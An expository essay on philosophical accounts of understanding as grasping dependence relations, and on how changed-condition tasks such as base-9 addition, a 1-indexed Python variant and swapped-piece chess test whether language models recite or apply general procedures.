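# Understanding as grasping what depends on what, and its test by changed tasks in language models

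## What are dependence, intervention and a changed task?

On one widely held view in philosophy, to understand something is to grasp what it depends on, meaning which conditions make it the way it is and how it would differ if they were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a mechanic who understands engines and can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. AI researchers run a related test on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They change one rule of a task that a model does well and measure how far its accuracy falls. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), for instance, Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked models to add in base 9, where the highest digit is 8.

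People disagree about how much such a test can show, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few terms from the theory of causation. This section introduces them using a lamp as an example.

### A lamp in one equation

Suppose that a lamp is on only if its switch is on and its bulb is intact. Write L for the lamp, S for the switch and B for the bulb, and let each of them be 1 (on, or intact) or 0 (off, or broken). Then

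L = S × B

There are four combinations of switch and bulb, and only one of them gives light. L, S and B are variables, meaning that each can take more than one value. L = S × B is a structural equation, which, unlike an ordinary algebraic equation, has a direction. By convention, the effect stands alone on the left and its causes are on the right. If the bulb is intact, algebra allows the equation to be rearranged as S = L ÷ B, but this would be false as a structural equation because making the lamp shine doesn't move the switch.

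The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill with three equations. The gas level equals the connection (0 or 1) times the knob position (0 to 3), the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame if someone has put it on the grill. Turning the knob can therefore change how the meat cooks by changing the gas level and the flame.

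The grill needs oxygen and the lamp needs current in the mains, but neither condition appears in the models' equations. People who build such models assume, usually correctly, that the omitted conditions stay fixed at values for which the equations hold.

### Setting the switch by hand

Suppose a timer normally controls the switch, so that S = T. Intervening on S means setting the switch yourself, whatever the timer is doing. To switch it on, you replace S = T with S = 1 and leave L = S × B unchanged. If the bulb is intact, the lamp comes on.

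An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside, which affects an outcome only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a useless drug, after which they recover better because of a placebo effect. The experimenter changed who took the drug, but the drug itself didn't cause the improvement. Another experimenter sets the needle of a barometer by hand, but first checks the air pressure and moves the needle to the position that matches it. The needle will still predict storms without causing them. The philosopher James Woodward's definition of an intervention rules out both cases. Randomised trials rule out the second kind by letting something like a coin flip decide who gets the drug.

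Now add a glow on the wall opposite the lamp. The glow appears when the lamp is on and at no other time: G = L. As a sign of the lamp it is perfect. As a way of controlling the lamp it is useless, since you can shine a torch at the wall all evening and the lamp will stay as it was. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work on causal models has been very influential, has a notation for the difference. Suppose that the lamp is on half of the time. Then

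P(L = 1 | G = 1) = 1

P(L = 1 | do(G = 1)) = 1/2

The first line is the probability that the lamp is on, given that you see a glow. The second is the probability that it is on, given that you made a glow yourself, which equals the probability you started with. The barometer differs slightly because the needle and the storm are both effects of air pressure, whereas the glow is an effect of the lamp. In both cases, you can use the sign to predict the lamp or the storm, but not to control it.

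Someone who had only watched the room could use the glow to predict whether the lamp was on, make no mistakes for years, and still not know how to turn it on.

### What if?

Someone who has the equation L = S × B can not only predict but also answer what-if questions, which are about how an outcome would differ if some condition were different. Suppose the lamp is on. If the switch were off, the lamp would be dark. If the switch were red, the lamp would still be on, which is why colour is not in the equation.

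If a lamp's switch is off and its bulb is broken, the lamp would not be on even if the switch were. The rule of thumb "switch on, light on" works nearly every day but fails here because it leaves out the bulb. Siegel's *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* summarises interventionism as the view that a model explains something by supplying information about what would happen if conditions were changed.

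But no stated dependence holds under every change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a spring. Within limits, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far you stretch it (F = −kX, where X is the distance stretched and k measures the spring's stiffness). If you stretch it too far, it breaks and the equation no longer describes it. The range of invariance of a stated dependence is the set of changes under which it still holds. This range is fairly narrow for the spring equation and very wide for Newton's law of gravitation, although that law also fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

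For the lamp, flipping the switch and swapping the bulb are inside the range. A power cut is outside it: S = 1, B = 1, and the room is dark anyway. One can mend this by promoting the mains current from an unwritten condition to a variable, P:

L = S × B × P

A power cut is now one more value that a variable can take. Someone with the longer equation can use it to answer all the questions they could answer with the shorter one, and some others, so it seems natural to think that grasp of a dependence comes in degrees.

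The dependence so far has been causal, but it need not be. An engine depends on its pistons and cylinders, and philosophers generally don't treat the relation between parts and whole as causal. Other cases look purely mathematical. Twenty-three strawberries can't be divided evenly among three children because 23 isn't divisible by three. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler proved that whether one can walk through Königsberg crossing each bridge exactly once depends on how the bridges connect. A city could intervene by building or demolishing a bridge, but the link between the layout and the possible walks is mathematical. Some philosophers, including Michael Strevens, would call even this explanation causal in an extended sense.

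The tests on language models require only a broad notion of dependence, in which one thing is as it is because of another, whether by causation, composition or mathematical rule. The digits of a sum depend on the number base in this sense. The base doesn't cause the digits, but it still makes sense to ask what the answer would be in another base.

### Two routes to a right answer

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. They then usually train it further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. The model answers by continuing that text one piece at a time.

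Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2023 the usual way to get a chain of thought was to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that this helped in most cases but made some models worse at a few tasks, including ordinary addition for one model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the international report, such models have become more common and have improved performance in mathematics.

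A model can reach a right answer by recitation or by a general procedure. Recitation means giving an answer or a solution pattern remembered from training, without working it out from the conditions stated. A general procedure takes those conditions as inputs, so it still works when they change. For example, there are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 8,100 possible sums, few enough that a model could in principle have stored them all from its training text. It could also have learned something like the method children use, adding column by column and carrying. Both routes give the same answers on ordinary sums, so a score of 100% doesn't show which one the model used.

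The traditional safeguard is to test a model on questions it has not seen before. This is hard to guarantee for models trained on text from the web, because that text may include the test questions, and larger models are better at memorising their training data. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum, so we should not expect each model to do only one or the other.

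A model trained to continue text is, to some extent, like the person in the example of the glow on the wall who has only watched the room, because it has a vast record of which things tend to occur together. The comparison is imperfect because the record also includes reports by people who flipped the switch and explanations by people who knew the wiring. We have to test whether a model learns the dependence itself from such a record.

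### Two things called "counterfactual"

Researchers describe many of these tests as "counterfactual", and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

In philosophy and in causal modelling, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if meat cooked over a high flame came out well done, a counterfactual is that it would have been rare had the flame been low. Judging such a claim can require inferring facts that nobody observed. Suppose a lamp's switch was off at eight o'clock and the room was dark, and at nine someone flipped the switch and the lamp came on. The lamp would have been on at eight if the switch had been on, assuming that nobody touched the bulb or the mains in between, because the bulb must already have been intact. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides this reasoning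 into three steps: abduction, or inferring the hidden facts from what one observed (the bulb was intact); intervention (put the switch on at eight); and prediction (the lamp would have been on).

In the other use, a counterfactual is a task whose usual conditions someone has altered. Imagine an electrician who has wired the lamp backwards, so that it is on only when the switch is off:

L = (1 − S) × B

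If a question states that a lamp is on whenever its switch is off and its bulb is intact, a reader told that both conditions hold can answer that the lamp is on. The question supplies all the information needed, and the reader only has to apply the new rule instead of the usual one. The task under its usual conditions is the default task, and the same kind of task under conditions that change the right answers is a counterfactual variant. Wu and colleagues require only that a variant depart from the default. They say that base-9 addition is not a novel concept, and they don't claim that their variants are absent from the training text.

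Vashishtha and colleagues object to this second use, and name Wu and colleagues among those who have blurred the distinction. They argue that if a problem states all of its conditions, a model can solve it as a new problem without inferring any hidden facts, so a good score is weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning in the full sense. Their objection to this use of the word seems right. It is a much weaker objection to the tests themselves, which mostly had another purpose, as Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge of many of the studies they criticise. Wu and colleagues note that people in the field use the term informally.

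Both uses involve changing a condition, which links the lamp to the tests. Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function whose right answer depends on the input x, such as the two numbers to add, and on a set of background conditions w, such as the base. In nearly all of the text that a model learns from, w has its default value. The base is like the current in the mains, a condition that people rarely mention because it rarely changes. A counterfactual variant changes w but keeps the general method of solution the same, and Wu and colleagues say this can be viewed informally as an intervention.

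Success or failure on a changed task does not by itself show whether a system grasps how the answer depends on w. A system that grasps the dependence should cope when w changes, and one that only recites should fail. But a model may succeed because it met the variant in training and recites that too, or fail because it misread the instruction or because the variant is harder.

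## Why do some philosophers say that to understand is to grasp what depends on what?

### The flagpole and its shadow

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole with a ten-metre shadow is ten metres tall. You can deduce the height from the shadow because light travels in straight lines, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. It is that tall because someone built it that way. Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height does explain why the shadow is that long.

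The flagpole example is a problem for the leading theory of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, whose main defender was Carl Hempel. On this theory, as Woodward describes it in *Explanation*, you explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances, which shows that people should have expected it. Both flagpole deductions therefore count as explanations. So does an example from Wesley Salmon: men who regularly take birth control pills don't get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so John Jones doesn't get pregnant. The deduction is valid, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

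What-if questions show what is missing. A shorter pole would have cast a shorter shadow, but wiping out the shadow with a floodlight wouldn't change the pole. If Jones stopped taking the pills, he still wouldn't get pregnant. Woodward (1997) built a theory on such questions in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, arguing that to explain an outcome is to trace how it would change if someone changed the conditions behind it. He defended the view at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003). The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarked that the title captures its thesis that the possibility of intervening is essential to causation and explanation.

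In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), Hitchcock and Woodward give explanations a standard form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

therefore Y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The top line gives the actual conditions, and the middle line gives how the outcome Y depends on them. So far this could be one of Hempel's deductions, but they add a requirement on the middle line. For at least some other values of the Xs, g must give the different value that Y would have taken if someone had set the Xs to those values. The middle line need not be a law of nature, and it may have exceptions. The birth control "law" fails this requirement because no change to Jones's pills would change the outcome.

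Their example is a plant whose height depends on how much water (X₁) and fertiliser (X₂) it gets:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

U covers all the unknown factors. Suppose that a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, a₂ is half a centimetre per gram and U is zero. With 10 litres and 20 grams, the plant grew to 30 centimetres. With 12 litres, it would have reached 34. Hitchcock and Woodward count this as an explanation of the plant's height, though a shallow one. With a thousand litres, the formula gives a height of 20 metres, but a real plant would have drowned.

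### How deep an explanation goes

Hitchcock and Woodward measure the depth of an explanation by its range of invariance, the set of changes under which the stated dependence still holds. They describe seven ways in which one generalisation can do better than another, including greater accuracy, a wider range and less sensitivity to how a change comes about. The plant formula contains only the season's total water, so it fails if a gardener pours all of it on the last day. A formula with a separate variable for each week's water would still hold.

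The improvement they call perhaps the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable, as with the mains current in the lamp's equation. Galileo's law for a falling body is h = 4.9t², where h is the height in metres and t the time in seconds. Newton's laws give, for short falls,

h = (GM/2R²)t²

where M and R are the mass and radius of the planet and G is a constant. On Earth the bracket works out at 4.9. On Mars it is about 1.9, so a fall that takes one second here takes about 1.6 seconds there. Galileo's law gives no answer for Mars, and no hint that the 4.9 depends on anything.

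They also describe a law that is right only at scattered points. Adapted to three heights, it looks like this:

h + (h − 5)(h − 10)(h − 20) = 4.9t²

At 5, 10 and 20 metres one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the formula agrees with Galileo's. Anyone who checked the law at only those three heights would find no error, but at 7 metres it gives a fall of 4.2 seconds when the right answer is 1.2. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such a law to a broken watch that is right twice a day, and they say that it explains nothing, even at 5 metres. They therefore require a generalisation to hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values.

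An explanation's depth depends on how many questions it lets you answer about the same object under other conditions, not on how many kinds of object it covers. If you join Galileo's law to a law about gases with the word "and", the result covers balloons as well as stones, but it doesn't explain any better why a stone took three seconds to land.

The measure is clearest when one range contains another, as Newton's contains Galileo's. When two ranges only overlap, Hitchcock and Woodward offer tentative preferences, so the measure doesn't rank all explanations by depth. They also concede that depth and accuracy can conflict, since a rough rule fitted to local data sometimes predicts better than the theory that explains more.

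### The boy and the fire chief

Understanding requires someone who understands, but an explanation can exist in a book that nobody has read. Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher of knowledge, illustrated the difference with an example that Grimm retells in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes the chief, who is reliable, so he seems to know why the house burned down. But Pritchard says the boy doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

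Alison Hills gives a parallel case in ethics. Suppose eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and you believe this because a trustworthy person told you. Then someone asks you about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, and you don't know what to say. According to Hills, you may well know why eating meat is wrong, but you don't understand why.

Both cases threaten an old idea, going back at least to Aristotle, that you understand why something happened when you know its cause. Grimm wants to keep the idea. He thinks people can know a cause in two ways, which he introduces with arithmetic. If your calculator shows that 207 + 86 = 293, and a mathematician tells you that this is necessarily so, you know both facts. But you still haven't seen for yourself that the sum couldn't have been different, and accepting more statements on trust won't make you see it.

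Grimm argues that causes work in the same way. The boy may simply assent to "the house burned down because of the wiring" and be able to repeat it to his friends. Or he may grasp how the wiring and the fire are related, and see that if the wires had been sound, then other things being equal, the house would still be standing. In general, someone who grasps that p because of q sees how a change in q would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in p. On this view, Pritchard and Hills have shown only that assent isn't enough for understanding.

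This also seems to help with Hills's case. If you see that the wrongness of eating meat depends on suffering, you can begin to answer a question about more humane farms, and you know that the answer for fish depends on whether fish suffer.

Grimm holds that the boy understands something about why the fire started, though the chief understands more, knowing what it was about the wiring that started it. One might object that the boy needs this knowledge too, since it seems to be the part that matters. But when your eyes water as you chop onions, you understand why, because you know that the onions are causing it and that the colour of your shirt makes no difference. A chemist can name the sulphur compounds responsible, so she can also say what would happen with another vegetable that contained them, or with an onion bred to lack them. If lacking the chemistry meant that you didn't understand,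 then lacking the underlying physics would mean that the chemist didn't either, and hardly anyone would understand anything.

The reply works against a demand for complete knowledge, but the boy still understands very little. He can answer one what-if question, and he could get that answer from the word "because". Grimm partly concedes this when he wonders whether anyone can genuinely assent to a causal claim without grasping that much. A boy who grasped less might only be parroting the chief. If that is right, assent without grasp is not knowledge, and Pritchard's boy either understands a little or doesn't know the cause.

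Grimm also extends his account beyond causes. Saint Francis was good because he was benevolent, but his goodness consisted in his benevolence rather than being caused by it. Xanthippe's widowhood depended on the death of her husband, Socrates, but his death didn't make her a widow by exerting a force on anything. Following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, Grimm treats causation as one of several kinds of dependence. He says we could call understanding "knowledge of dependencies" or keep the word "cause" and use it broadly, and he thinks the choice matters little. Hitchcock and Woodward leave room for the same extension. Whether planets can have stable orbits is often said to depend on how many dimensions space and time have. Nobody can intervene to change that number, but physicists can ask what would happen if it were different, so this dependence may provide an explanation that isn't causal.

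### A model of the whole thing

People also speak of understanding an engine or an economy, as well as understanding why something happened. Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* defines this first kind of understanding. Someone understands a phenomenon, on this definition, if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations involving the phenomenon or its relevant parts. The degree of understanding is proportional to the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness.

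Dellsén uses "model" to mean a structure with a key that links its parts to parts of the world. For example, L = S × B becomes a model once someone has said what its letters stand for, such as L for the lamp. A model is less accurate if it includes a dependence that doesn't exist, and less comprehensive if it omits one that does. These two criteria can conflict. Sometimes a slightly false model covers so much more than a more accurate one that people understand better with it, which is one reason why scientists idealise.

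Dellsén says that what counts as "sufficiently" good depends on the context. The threshold for saying that someone understands the heart is higher in a hospital than in a school. This could settle the dispute about the boy, because Grimm can be right that he has some understanding while Pritchard is right that it falls short of what we would ordinarily call understanding.

A good model also includes what does *not* depend on what, and Dellsén uses this to argue that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. Galileo's argument about falling bodies is an example. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster, which is a contradiction. From this you learn that the acceleration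 doesn't depend on the mass, but not what it does depend on. Similarly, the sun and the moon look the same size in the sky because the sun is about 400 times wider and about 400 times farther away. Astronomers suspected a connection for generations, but there is none, and you understand the matter better once you learn that the match is a coincidence.

Other facts may have no explanation. Suppose an electron goes left or right with equal chance, and nothing determines which way it goes. Someone who knows this understands the system better than someone still looking for a hidden cause. A possible real example is the number, roughly 1/137, that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure it but have no accepted theory of why it has that value. If there is no reason, finding this out would improve their understanding.

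Dellsén's remaining example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, and Bohr explained this by supposing that electrons circle the nucleus only at certain fixed distances, so that an atom gains and loses energy in fixed amounts. He assumed these distances without explaining them, so he explained the light but not the atom, yet people credit him with a better understanding of the atom.

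Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science who ties understanding to explanation, answers some of these arguments. He says that Galileo's reasoning rules out bad explanations, which gives us only "proto-understanding", a step towards understanding. He also thinks that a chance of one half can explain why the electron went left. Dellsén admits that his cases don't refute such views, and the Bohr case seems weak, since a critic can say that Bohr improved our understanding of hydrogen's light. The case of the falling stones is harder to dismiss, because someone who knows that mass makes no difference can answer many what-if questions correctly.

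### Hares and lynxes

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept Dellsén's basic idea but think that he has failed to separate a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. Their main example is a standard pair of equations for a population of prey, x, and a population of predators, y. Call them hares and lynxes:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

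The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Hares multiply at a rate α, and lynxes eat them at a rate set by β. Eating hares lets lynxes multiply at a rate set by δ, and lynxes die at a rate γ.

Suppose someone grasps only which things depend on which: the growth of the hare population depends on the hares' natural rate of increase and on predation, and the growth of the lynx population depends on its death rate and on the hares it eats. This list is accurate and includes every dependence in the equations, so by Dellsén's two standards it is about as good as it could be. But one can't tell from it that the populations rise and fall in cycles, with more hares leading to more lynxes, or answer a simple what-if question about numbers. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.1, the first equation implies that the hares increase when there are fewer than 10 lynxes and decline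 when there are more, which one couldn't work out from the list alone.

Their other objection is that scientists also know where their models stop working. A physicist who treats a basketball as a point without spin knows that this works for estimating the angle of a shot but not for giving advice about backspin. A biologist who samples a lake with a net knows that her figures can't include fish small enough to slip through the mesh. These facts are about how a model relates to the world, so they aren't among the dependences inside the model.

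The repair adds two standards to accuracy and comprehensiveness. One is closeness to the accepted scientific models of the subject, which Linnemann and Michels call "scientific model embeddedness". The other is information about the limits of those models, attached to the relevant part of the network. These limits can rule out understanding on their own, because where a scientific model doesn't apply, nobody gains genuine scientific understanding from a dependency model based on it, however detailed the dependency model is.

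The example of the hares and lynxes shows a real gap in Dellsén's account, but it isn't obvious that closeness to science should fill it. The list fails because it leaves out how much one thing changes with another, and Woodward's function g already supplies that. Linnemann and Michels mention that one could stretch "accuracy" to cover it, but they prefer a separate standard because scientists often have several models of one subject. Measuring people against accepted models also seems awkward when a scientist's own model is better. The point about limits seems more important. Two people may both know that a spring pulls back in proportion to the stretch, and so give the same answers for every small stretch, but only one may know that the spring will break if stretched too far.

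### What does "grasp" add?

Everyone in this debate uses the word "grasp", and Dellsén says he uses it as a placeholder for whatever relation holds between a mind and its model. Grasping can't just be a feeling because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals move a bicycle, but are quite wrong.

Hills treats grasping as a set of abilities. In *Understanding Why* (2016) she lists six. If you understand why the house burned down, you can:

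- follow someone else's explanation of the fire;
- explain it in your own words;
- conclude, from the information that the wiring was faulty, that there would be or would probably be a fire;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as an overloaded socket next door;
- give the wiring as the reason when someone tells you about the fire;
- give the right reason in a similar case.

She calls this having "cognitive control" over the relation between the reason and what it explains. The similar cases matter most, because someone could prepare for the others by memorising a single sentence.

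Others start with a mental model and explain the abilities as following from it. The encyclopedia describes later work in which Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map whose values can change. To take in such a map properly, you have to be able to anticipate how changing one value would change the others. Dellsén notes that some psychologists think people literally reason with mental models, but he doesn't want his account to depend on that. For his account, a set of beliefs that describes the model would be enough.

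Khalifa and Emily Sullivan deny that the abilities involved in understanding need a special account. Sullivan argues that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires being able to notice when it changes. If ordinary knowledge requires abilities too, then the abilities in understanding give no reason to treat it as more than knowledge. Morita (2026) replies in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* that this kind of argument confuses what you need to get knowledge with what understanding consists of. That seems a fair reply to the traffic light example. You need eyesight to know that the light is red, but eyesight isn't part of that knowledge, whereas being able to say what would happen with different wiring does seem to be part of understanding the fire.

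On any view of grasping, understanding comes in degrees, because there is nearly always another what-if question to answer. You either know that the lamp is on or you don't, but we can say whether you understand the lamp only after deciding how much understanding is enough.

### A table with all the answers

Suppose that something gives the right answer to every what-if question about a subject. Must it understand the subject?

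In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that being intelligent is just being able to respond sensibly. He imagined a machine whose makers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed length of time. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a human being for as long as the stored conversations last. Block thought that the machine had no intelligence, and that any intelligence in its replies was that of the people who wrote them.

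The same machine is a problem for the idea that understanding is just the ability to answer what-if questions. If a lamp has 300 switches and lights only when all of them are on, a complete table for it has 2³⁰⁰ rows, one for each setting, and a device that looks up the right row will never make a mistake. Unlike the broken-watch law, the table has no gaps. Requiring Hills's six abilities doesn't rule out the device either, if we judge them only by what it prints, because its makers could also store explanations and similar cases. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* makes a similar point about a real machine, the Watson computer, which "has no grasp of what makes its answers correct", and adds that people know some things in this way too.

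Grimm can agree with Block. He says that people who grasp a dependence can characteristically answer what-if questions, which allows that something else might answer them without grasping anything. Dellsén's position is less clear. In a sense the table contains the whole network, since one could work out what the lamp depends on by comparing rows that differ in a single switch. But his placeholder leaves open whether a device that only looks up rows *grasps* that network.

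A common reply is that such a table couldn't exist. With 300 switches it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The definition still fails, because Block needed only a machine that is possible in principle. But the reply does make right answers good evidence, since something that answers correctly over a range far too large for it to store isn't looking the answers up. The reply doesn't work for small subjects. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers, in every base from 2 to 16, has 208,352 entries and would fit easily on a phone.

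If an electrician wires the lamp's seventh switch backwards, someone who has the equation can replace S₇ with 1 − S₇ and keep using it. The device needs a new table from someone who has already worked out the answers. Block's defenders can include the rewired lamps in the original table too, though this would make it even larger. But the example suggests that the device lacks a single thing that stands for the seventh switch and that it uses in all its answers.

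### Hearing it from someone else

Something similar can happen to a person. Suppose the fire chief tells the boy a hundred things about what would have happened with newer cables, with a working fuse, or with nobody using the heater, and the boy remembers them all. By Grimm's comparison with arithmetic, this shouldn't be enough for understanding, because the boy has only accepted more sentences on trust, even if they are about what would have happened.

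Hills thinks that understanding is hard or impossible to hand over in this way because it is an ability, and you can't give someone an ability by describing it. But sometimes it seems easy, as when you ask a friend why she is late, she says "traffic", and you understand. Grimm's explanation is that you already have what you need to use the word. You know about roads and rush hours, so you could say that she would have been on time if she had taken the train. The boy has very little to connect the chief's hundred facts to. He might still find the pattern in them, and then he could answer the hundred-and-first question. If he can't, his understanding seems to amount to no more than a good memory.

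This doesn't mean that the source of an answer settles whether someone understands it. Jonathan Kvanvig, another philosopher of knowledge, imagines a reader who picks up the one accurate history book in a room full of falsified ones and learns from it why the Comanche dominated the southern plains. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't *know* why, because she chose the right book by luck. Kvanvig says that she still understands, because she sees how the facts are connected. Pritchard accepts this kind of luck but not every kind, and others reject it altogether. If Kvanvig is right, someone who first learned a pattern by rote may still come to understand it.

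### Could there be understanding without it?

On Khalifa's view, the boy already has some understanding. Dellsén quotes him as saying that you have minimal understanding of why p if you believe that q explains why p and that belief is approximately true. This definition doesn't require you to answer a what-if question. You understand more as you grasp more of a good explanation.

Paulina Sliwa goes further in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), arguing that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. On her view, understanding why the lamp went out is simply knowing why it went out. Part of her case is that "She understands why the lamp went out, but she doesn't know why it went out" sounds like a contradiction. Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* (2019) disputes what this linguistic evidence shows and argues that Sliwa's view leads to an infinite regress.

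The odd-sounding sentence suggests that you can't understand why something happened without knowing why, but it doesn't show that you can know why without grasping any dependence. Grimm suspects that nobody really believes one thing happened because of another without seeing that changing the first would make a difference to the second. If he is right, Sliwa's view and Grimm's hardly differ about the simplest cases. They disagree only about someone who knows why the lamp went out but can't answer any what-if question about it. Such a person is hard to imagine, unless they are repeating words they don't understand.

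Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* departs further from the dependence view by leaving dependence out of the definition. Wilkenfeld holds that to understand something is to have a compact representation of it, a "kernel", and to be able to generate the information one needs from that kernel. For the lamp with 300 switches, "it lights only if every switch is on" is a kernel. On this account, Block's device does not understand, because a table with a row for every setting compresses nothing.

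But a compact rule need not describe what depends on what. "The lamp is on whenever the wall opposite glows" is short, and you can generate any number of true statements from it. If you only need to know whether the lamp is on, knowing this rule seems to count as understanding the lamp. Wilkenfeld could answer that people usually need to know more. Someone who has to turn the lamp on, for instance, needs to know about the switch.

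## How can a changed task separate recitation from understanding?

Recitation and a general procedure give the same answers on ordinary sums, so telling them apart requires questions on which their answers differ. Wu and colleagues create such questions by changing the conditions under which people normally solve a problem.

### Changing w instead of x

They write a task as a function,

f_w(x) = y

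where x is the input ("27 + 62"), w is the set of background conditions (including that numbers are in base 10) and y is the right answer. An ordinary test gives the model new values of x and leaves w alone. Wu and colleagues change w. In programming, w includes whether the first item of a list has the number 0 or the number 1. In chess, it includes where the knights and bishops start.

The prompt states the new condition along with the question, and the experimenter compares the model's accuracy on the default task and on the variant. Wu and colleagues argue that if the two tasks are equally hard, any drop in accuracy on the variant comes from the model being fitted to the usual conditions. But equal difficulty is hard to establish, and they admit that an objective measure of it may not exist.

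A model that has memorised base 10 perfectly and only recites should score 100% on the default task. In base 9 it will give base-10 answers or guess, and score close to zero. A model with a general procedure should do equally well in both bases, though it may make mistakes in either.

Most models presumably do some of each. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share r of the default questions and to none of the variants, and works out everything else by a procedure that succeeds with probability g. Then

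default accuracy = r + (1 − r)g

variant accuracy = g

gap = r(1 − g)

If r is 0.75 and g is 0.6, the model scores 90% on the default task and 60% on the variant. If it scores 100% and 40%, it must have memorized every default answer, but it also has a general procedure that works 40% of the time. So a large gap doesn't show that a model has no general procedure. The absence of a gap doesn't show that it never recites, either, because when g is 1 the gap is zero whatever r is. Most adults, for example, know 7 + 8 by heart but could also work it out.

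Wu and colleagues also look for other signs of memory. They chose bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, and bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but hardly ever used. Accuracy should depend on how common a base is if the model relies on memory, but not if it uses a general procedure. They also expect accuracy to fall more on longer sums if the model works answers out than if it remembers them. This second sign seems less reliable, since there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and a model can't have memorised many of them.

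### 27 + 62

Take the digits a and b in one column of a sum, with a carry c from the column to the right. In base k,

digit to write = (a + b + c) mod k

carry = ⌊(a + b + c) / k⌋

Here "mod k" means the remainder after dividing by k, and the brackets mean the whole part of the result.

| Base | Right-hand column | Left-hand column | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 + 2 is nine: write 1, carry 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 is nine: write 1, carry 1 | 111 |
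| 9 | nine: write 0, carry 1 | nine: write 0, carry 1 | 100 |
| 10 | nine: write 9 | 2 + 6 is eight: write 8 | 89 |
| 11 | nine: write 9 | eight: write 8 | 89 |
| 16 | nine: write 9 | eight: write 8 | 89 |

The rule is the same in every row, and only k differs. A model could also have learned the rule with k fixed at 10. It would then add any base-10 sum correctly, including new ones, but would still write 89 in base 9, which has no digit 9. The fixed 10 is like the 4.9 in Galileo's law. So a model that fails in base 9 may have memorised a method that works in only one base, without memorising any sums.

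In bases 11 and 16 the answer is 89 again, so this sum can't distinguish a model that uses the base from one that ignores it. Wu and colleagues keep only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. Of the 5,184 sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, 1,260 have no column that adds up to nine or more, so their answers are the same as in base 10. Without the filter, a model that ignored the base would score about 24% and appear to partly understand it. However, every base-9 sum that passes the filter involves a carry, while about a quarter of ordinary base-10 sums involve none, so the base-9 questions are slightly harder for a reason other than unfamiliarity.

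Wu and colleagues also ask models whether short chess openings are legal. They use 200 openings that are legal only with the normal starting positions and 200 that are legal only with knights and bishops swapped. On the swapped board, a model that knows ordinary chess perfectly but ignores the swap gets every question wrong, while a model that guesses gets about half of them right.

Another general way to do the sum is to convert to base 10 and back. In base 9, 27 is the number we usually write as 25, and 62 is 56. These add up to 81, which is nine nines, or 100 in base 9. A model that converts this way can use a remembered base-10 sum in the middle, and we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it did. So recitation can be one step in a procedure that still takes the base as an input.

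### Did the model take in the change?

If a model answers a base-9 addition problem with 89, it may be unable to add in base 9, or the words "base 9" may have had no effect on its answer. To separate these possibilities, Wu and colleagues use a comprehension check, an easier question under the same stated condition. For arithmetic, they ask which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. They use 100 numbers that end in the base's highest digit, where adding 1 requires a carry, and 100 that end in 0, where it doesn't.

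The programming variant uses ThonPy, a made-up language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1. Part of the check is to give item 4 of "qrstu", which is "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. When a model has to draw a house upside down, it must also draw a line at the top of the original picture, and the line should end up at the bottom.

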